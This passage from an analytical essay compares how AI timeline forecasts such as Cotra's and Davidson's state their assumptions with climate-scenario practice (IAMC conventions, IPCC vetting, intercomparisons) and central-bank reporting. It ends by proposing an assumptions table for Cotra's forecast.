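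Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, attributed this kind of overconfidence to her use of single values for inputs like algorithmic progress. Whatever the exact rate of that progress, early dates would have looked much more likely from the start if she had used a range that included threefold growth.

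### When will the economic assumptions face a test?

Crox's and Alexander's comparisons show that holding the economy fixed was not the main source of error up to 2025. They can't show that this assumption is safe for longer forecasts, because it made almost no difference over that period.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, Cotra's spending cap was about $233 billion in 2021, nearly 600 times the cost of GPT-4.5. In Davidson's simulations, growth is at first 3.3% a year instead of 3%, which over five years would change a developer's budget by only about 1.5%. A forecaster who believed in Davidson's feedback and one who ignored it would have made nearly the same forecast for 2025, so the outcome can't be used to choose between them. Feedback within AI research had also barely begun by then.

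This could change within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and mid-2022. If costs kept growing at that pace from $400 million in early 2025, a run would cost $233 billion around the end of 2030, more than a decade before Cotra's spending path reaches the cap.

Chips may become a limit at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. The largest run's share of the world's new chips therefore doubles every year. If that share were 2% today, the largest run would need all of them in less than six years. So far the leading labs have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI argues that once this is no longer possible, the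 labs can keep up their pace only if chip production speeds up. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so this would require "dramatic economic changes". From then on, a forecast of training compute would depend directly on economic growth, interest rates and the price of chips.

The input that causes the most error early on need not be the one that matters later. In Burgess and colleagues' comparison, GDP per person explains most of the gap up to 2017. But when they compare the scenarios with the IEA's projections for 2020 to 2040, much of the gap comes from carbon per unit of energy, because the scenarios expect a large expansion of coal. Correcting only the growth figures in 2017 would have left the coal assumption in place.

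GDP could eventually provide a test of AI forecasts. If AI could do most cognitive work while the world economy was still growing at 3%, Davidson's feedback from GDP would look too strong, or businesses would be taking far longer to adopt AI than he assumed. Data on how much of that work firms had handed over to AI would help distinguish these explanations.

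## How should a forecast state its assumptions?

People sometimes quote different versions of Cotra's forecast because her template, Hadshar's list of her inputs and Epoch AI's summary disagree in places. The right numbers were all public, but no single table listed them all. Climate researchers have had the same trouble with thousands of scenarios, and they now follow fairly strict rules for recording assumptions.

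### From a story to named numbers

Climate modellers usually start from a storyline and turn it into numbers, as they did with SSP5. For its 2022 assessment, the IPCC picked five "illustrative mitigation pathways", each a different strategy for limiting warming. One relies heavily on renewable energy and another on low energy demand (IIASA 2022). Each pathway has both a narrative and a model run. Having both helps readers catch mistakes, such as a story about frugal consumers next to a table in which energy use doubles.

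The numbers need shared names and units. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modelling teams' own association, set the naming conventions that IIASA's databases follow. Names run from the general to the specific, so `Emissions|CO2|Energy|Demand|Transportation|Aviation` means carbon dioxide from aircraft, within transport, within energy demand. In 2019 the world emitted 44.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if you count deforestation and other land use, but 37.6 billion from fossil fuels and industry alone. Two modellers who agreed on both figures could therefore report "CO2 emissions" that differ by 15%.

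"Compute" is a poor label for an assumption because it can mean either physical or effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the ratio of effective to physical compute rises 243-fold in five years.

### What the IPCC did with 2,266 scenarios

The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions accepted scenarios from September 2019 to July 2021. Each had to appear in a peer-reviewed paper or in a report that the IPCC judged eligible. The public database holds 3,131 scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks, some of which cover only one country or industry.

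Teams submitted 2,266 scenarios with global data, and the IPCC's writing team compared them with recent records. About three quarters passed. Kikstra and colleagues (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*, list the checks and how many scenarios fell outside each:

| Check | Recorded value | Allowed range | Scenarios outside |
|---|---|---|---|
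| All CO₂ emissions, 2019 | 44.3 billion tonnes | ±40% | 23 |
| CO₂ from fossil fuels and industry, 2019 | 37.6 billion tonnes | ±20% | 55 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | ±20% | 139 |
| Change in fossil and industrial CO₂, 2010–2020 | – | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| Carbon captured from energy, 2020 | – | 0 to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 exajoules | ±20% | 73 |
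| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 exajoules | ±30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 exajoules | ±50% | 377 |

More scenarios failed the rule on solar and wind than any other rule, even though it allowed the widest percentage range. Modellers' tendency to underestimate solar power may explain some of this, though a scenario could also fail by having too much. The failures under each rule add up to 1,084, nearly twice the number of scenarios that failed, so a failing scenario typically broke more than one rule. The writing team chose the ranges by expert judgement.

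A scenario that passed also needed enough data for the IPCC's researchers to estimate the temperature it would lead to. They adjusted each scenario to match historical emissions, estimated emissions of any missing gases from how gases move together in other scenarios, and then ran simple climate models. Kikstra and colleagues warn that if a scenario lacks figures for methane or land use, the estimates that fill the gap may contradict its storyline. Only 1,202 scenarios, just over half of those submitted, had enough data.

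IIASA has released two numbered versions of the database and asks users to cite the one they used. The code that turns emissions into temperatures is public too, so researchers can repeat the calculation or run a new scenario through it.

### Scenarios that have become impossible

The IAMC now keeps a public list of checks, with a data source and a reason for each threshold. One check allows carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry to differ from the historical record by up to 20% in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. Because the pandemic distorted 2020, modellers may match either the 2020 figure or the 2018–2022 average, whichever is easier. Several models had reported more solar electricity than their reported solar capacity could generate, so the IAMC loosened that check and published the exception.

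A scenario that fails historical vetting "is or has become impossible", often just because it is old, according to the IAMC's *Historical Vetting*. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* reports that only a minority of the more than 1,500 scenarios gathered since the 2022 assessment fit the trends of 2015 to 2025, and that 162 remained after further checks on feasibility and sustainability. The scenarios come from the Scenario Compass Initiative, a database that accepts submissions continuously and will also supply the next IPCC assessment, according to the IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*.

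Neither the 2022 list nor the current one includes a check on GDP, so a scenario with badly overestimated growth could pass every historical check as long as its energy use and emissions stayed within range. Burgess and colleagues found that GDP per person was the main error in climate baselines up to 2017.

A similar screen for AI forecasts would need wider ranges. If emissions grow by 1% a year, a 20% error is about 18 years of growth. The compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a 20% error there is about six weeks of growth. Allowing a factor of five in either direction would be more sensible, since a forecast could then be a year early or late. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson's forecast of growth in training compute would have passed this test in 2025, since it was off by a factor of about 3.5 over five years, but their figure for algorithms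 was off by a factor of about 65 and would have failed.

### Several models, one set of inputs

In a model intercomparison, several teams run the same inputs through their own models. According to IIASA, seven teams did this for the new ScenarioMIP scenarios, using common figures for population and economic development. The IAMC has published the protocol and a template for a study of national pathways, and teams can submit until 31 December 2026.

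When the inputs match, any difference in the results must come from the models. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) gives an example. Some models assume that decision-makers can foresee the whole century, while others include market frictions and assume that decision-makers update their plans every few years. Cutting emissions tends to be more expensive in the second kind. Nappo argues that comparing models reveals assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden.

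Davidson did this on a small scale when he ran the same range of compute requirements through his own model and Cotra's method. A larger exercise could add GATE and the AI Futures Model, but the latter measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete, so the teams would first have to agree on a common unit.

Models compared in a study may all share a wrong input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The low forecasts of AI's effect on growth agree partly because they share an input that may be wrong.

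### A few models decide what looks possible

The scenarios that passed the IPCC's checks came from about two dozen integrated assessment models, and some teams submitted far more than others. Nappo concludes that the average scenario therefore has no meaning as a probability. The Scenario Compass Initiative also warns its users about this.

In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much the imbalance matters by giving less weight to scenarios that closely resemble others. Among the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, this moved the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. The median year for net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changed.

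The ten-year shift is less dramatic than it sounds. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gases this century, so the median date is set by one of the last scenarios to reach it. A small change in weights can therefore move the median a long way. Among those 50 alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068.

The more serious criticism concerns what the models can represent. Cointe's *Scenarios*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, reviews the argument over technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many scenarios that meet the climate targets rely heavily on these technologies, although they don't exist at scale, and critics say this makes them seem unavoidable. The scenarios rely on them partly because many models look for the cheapest way to reach a target and discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5%, spending $200 to remove a tonne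 in 55 years counts as about $14 today, so the model will choose it over a $50 cut now. Someone who reads only the results will see a need for carbon removal and may never learn about the discount rate.

Cointe adds that the models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and that they hardly consider futures without economic growth. The newer scenarios have not fixed this. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) finds that most still follow storylines close to SSP1 or SSP2, even though their numbers vary widely.

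Many assumptions are also hidden in code that even other experts struggle to follow. Modellers have responded by documenting their models in a wiki and, increasingly, by publishing the code. The IPCC added an annex to its 2022 report, *Scenarios and Modelling Methods*, partly to disclose assumptions and key parameters. But Cointe thinks models this complex will always be somewhat opaque. She also observes that a scenario's caveats often get lost when other people use it, even if its developers stated them clearly. RCP8.5 is the obvious example, but it also happened with the IPCC's 1992 scenarios, when many researchers used one high-emission scenario as their baseline despite explicit advice to use all six.

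### Choosing what to compare against

A hypothetical country would emit 120 million tonnes in 2040 with no climate policy and 90 million under laws it has already passed. A new plan would lower emissions to 70 million. The government can claim a cut of 50 million or 20 million, depending on its *reference scenario*, the future it compares the plan with.

Modellers have often used a future with no climate policy as the reference. Grant and colleagues (2020) argue that different policy questions call for different references. For a government weighing a new plan, the laws already passed are a better starting point. Many reference scenarios also leave out the economic harm from climate change, and Grant and colleagues add that this omission matters most in scenarios with no climate policy.

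Measuring AI's whole contribution to growth requires a baseline without AI, while studying a tax on AI chips requires one with AI but without the tax. CBO's baseline includes a small boost from AI, so it fits neither purpose exactly, and a forecaster who starts from it should state how large that boost is.

### What central banks print beside the forecast

A central bank that forecasts inflation has to assume a path for interest rates, even though it sets them. The Bank of England has long used the path that financial markets expect, printed that path in the same report, and added a second forecast in which rates don't change. The central banks of Norway and Sweden publish their own forecasts of the rates they will set. These rate paths are endogenous, meaning they respond to the rest of the forecast, unlike the exogenous market path.

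When forecasters publish a path they have taken as given, readers can infer what they think of it. For example, if the Bank of England aims for 2% inflation but forecasts 1.6% in three years' time, assuming interest rates follow the path markets expect, traders can infer that its policymakers think those rates are too high.

An AI forecaster could do the same with investment. The AI Futures Model's fixed compute path resembles the market path, and GATE's planner resembles the Norwegian approach. Whitfill and colleagues came closest to the Bank of England when they based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections and said so. If a forecast based on such a path showed AI earning trillions of dollars just as investment levelled off, readers would have good reason to think the path was too low.

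### How AI forecasters do it now

Anyone can change the inputs to GATE or the AI Futures Model online and see the result at once. Epoch AI tells users that GATE's results are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and it trusts their general patterns more than the numbers. It also warns that the software can fail to find the right solution for some settings, and suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether the answer jumps.

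The AI Futures Project goes further by stating which way its omissions bias the results and by publishing both the model's forecast and the forecasters' adjusted one.

Many visitors will never move the sliders, though, so the defaults matter a great deal. Epoch AI itself says GATE's defaults produce unrealistic investment. Users can also combine settings that make no sense together, such as disappointing AI and soaring investment, which a storyline would help prevent.

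The scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), have the opposite strengths. They consist of five stories with two endings each, and each story has a short list of baseline assumptions, mostly in words. In "Plateau", for instance, investors lose enthusiasm because of geopolitical tension and weak results, but the list has no figure for the change. Like the UK and OECD scenarios, the stories have no probabilities.

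CFG does publish some numbers in an appendix. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in the fastest scenario, and growth slows over time. The appendix carefully defines the unit for training-run size as physical operations at stated levels of precision. Definitions elsewhere are less consistent. CFG's table defines a "narrow" US lead over China as less than one year, but a later passage on the same page defines it as at least one year. Shared definitions like the IAMC's are meant to catch this kind of inconsistency.

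How CFG chose its main factors matters more for the economy. It cut 25 factors to nine, partly by asking which were most independent of one another. Testing for independence is a sensible way to generate distinct stories, but it tends to remove the links through which AI and the economy affect each other. CFG set aside a global economic crisis because it acts on AI funding from outside, and job losses because they follow from what AI can do.

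### An assumptions statement for Cotra's forecast

The statement below combines these practices in a new format, which no organisation has adopted as a standard. It names the version and gives units, as a climate database does, and it compares each input with the record. It also gives the expected direction of error, as the AI Futures Project does. The numbers in the second column are Cotra's. The entries on labor and policy are inferred from what her calculation leaves out, and the estimates of feedback are rough.

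| Item | Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and version | Year when a developer can afford to train a transformative model; 2020 draft, median 2050 | Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022 |
| Growth | GDP of the largest economy grows 3% a year until 2100 | US growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947 |
| Compute prices | $1 buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025; the price halves every 2.5 years, then levels off | Alexander judged this close; Cotra cut her estimate of the price about tenfold in 2022 |
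| Spending share | Largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2 years, up to 1% of GDP | GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million |
| Labor | No wages or employment; AI does not speed up research; compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit | Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year |
| Policy | No limits on training runs or chip sales | The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
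| Feedbacks left out | AI's effects on GDP, chip prices, interest rates and research, and any further rise in the spending share | Together about +1.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute over twenty years, or +0.4 if algorithms reach a thousandfold limit |
| Expected direction of error | Date too late, mainly because of research | A lasting chip shortage would push the other way |
| Horizon | 2025 to 2100 | GDP growth matters once spending reaches its cap, in 2042 on Cotra's path or around 2030 if costs keep tripling each year |

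A reader who wants to combine Cotra's date with a wage forecast can see from the labor row that her calculation does not help predict wages.

Climate practice would also require a storyline. For Cotra's inputs, it might be that developers spend more and more on AI until a single training run costs 1% of GDP, and they eventually build AI that can make the economy grow ten times faster, but the economy keeps growing at 3% until 2100. A forecaster who had to write this down would probably have assumed that 3% growth would end when the AI arrived.
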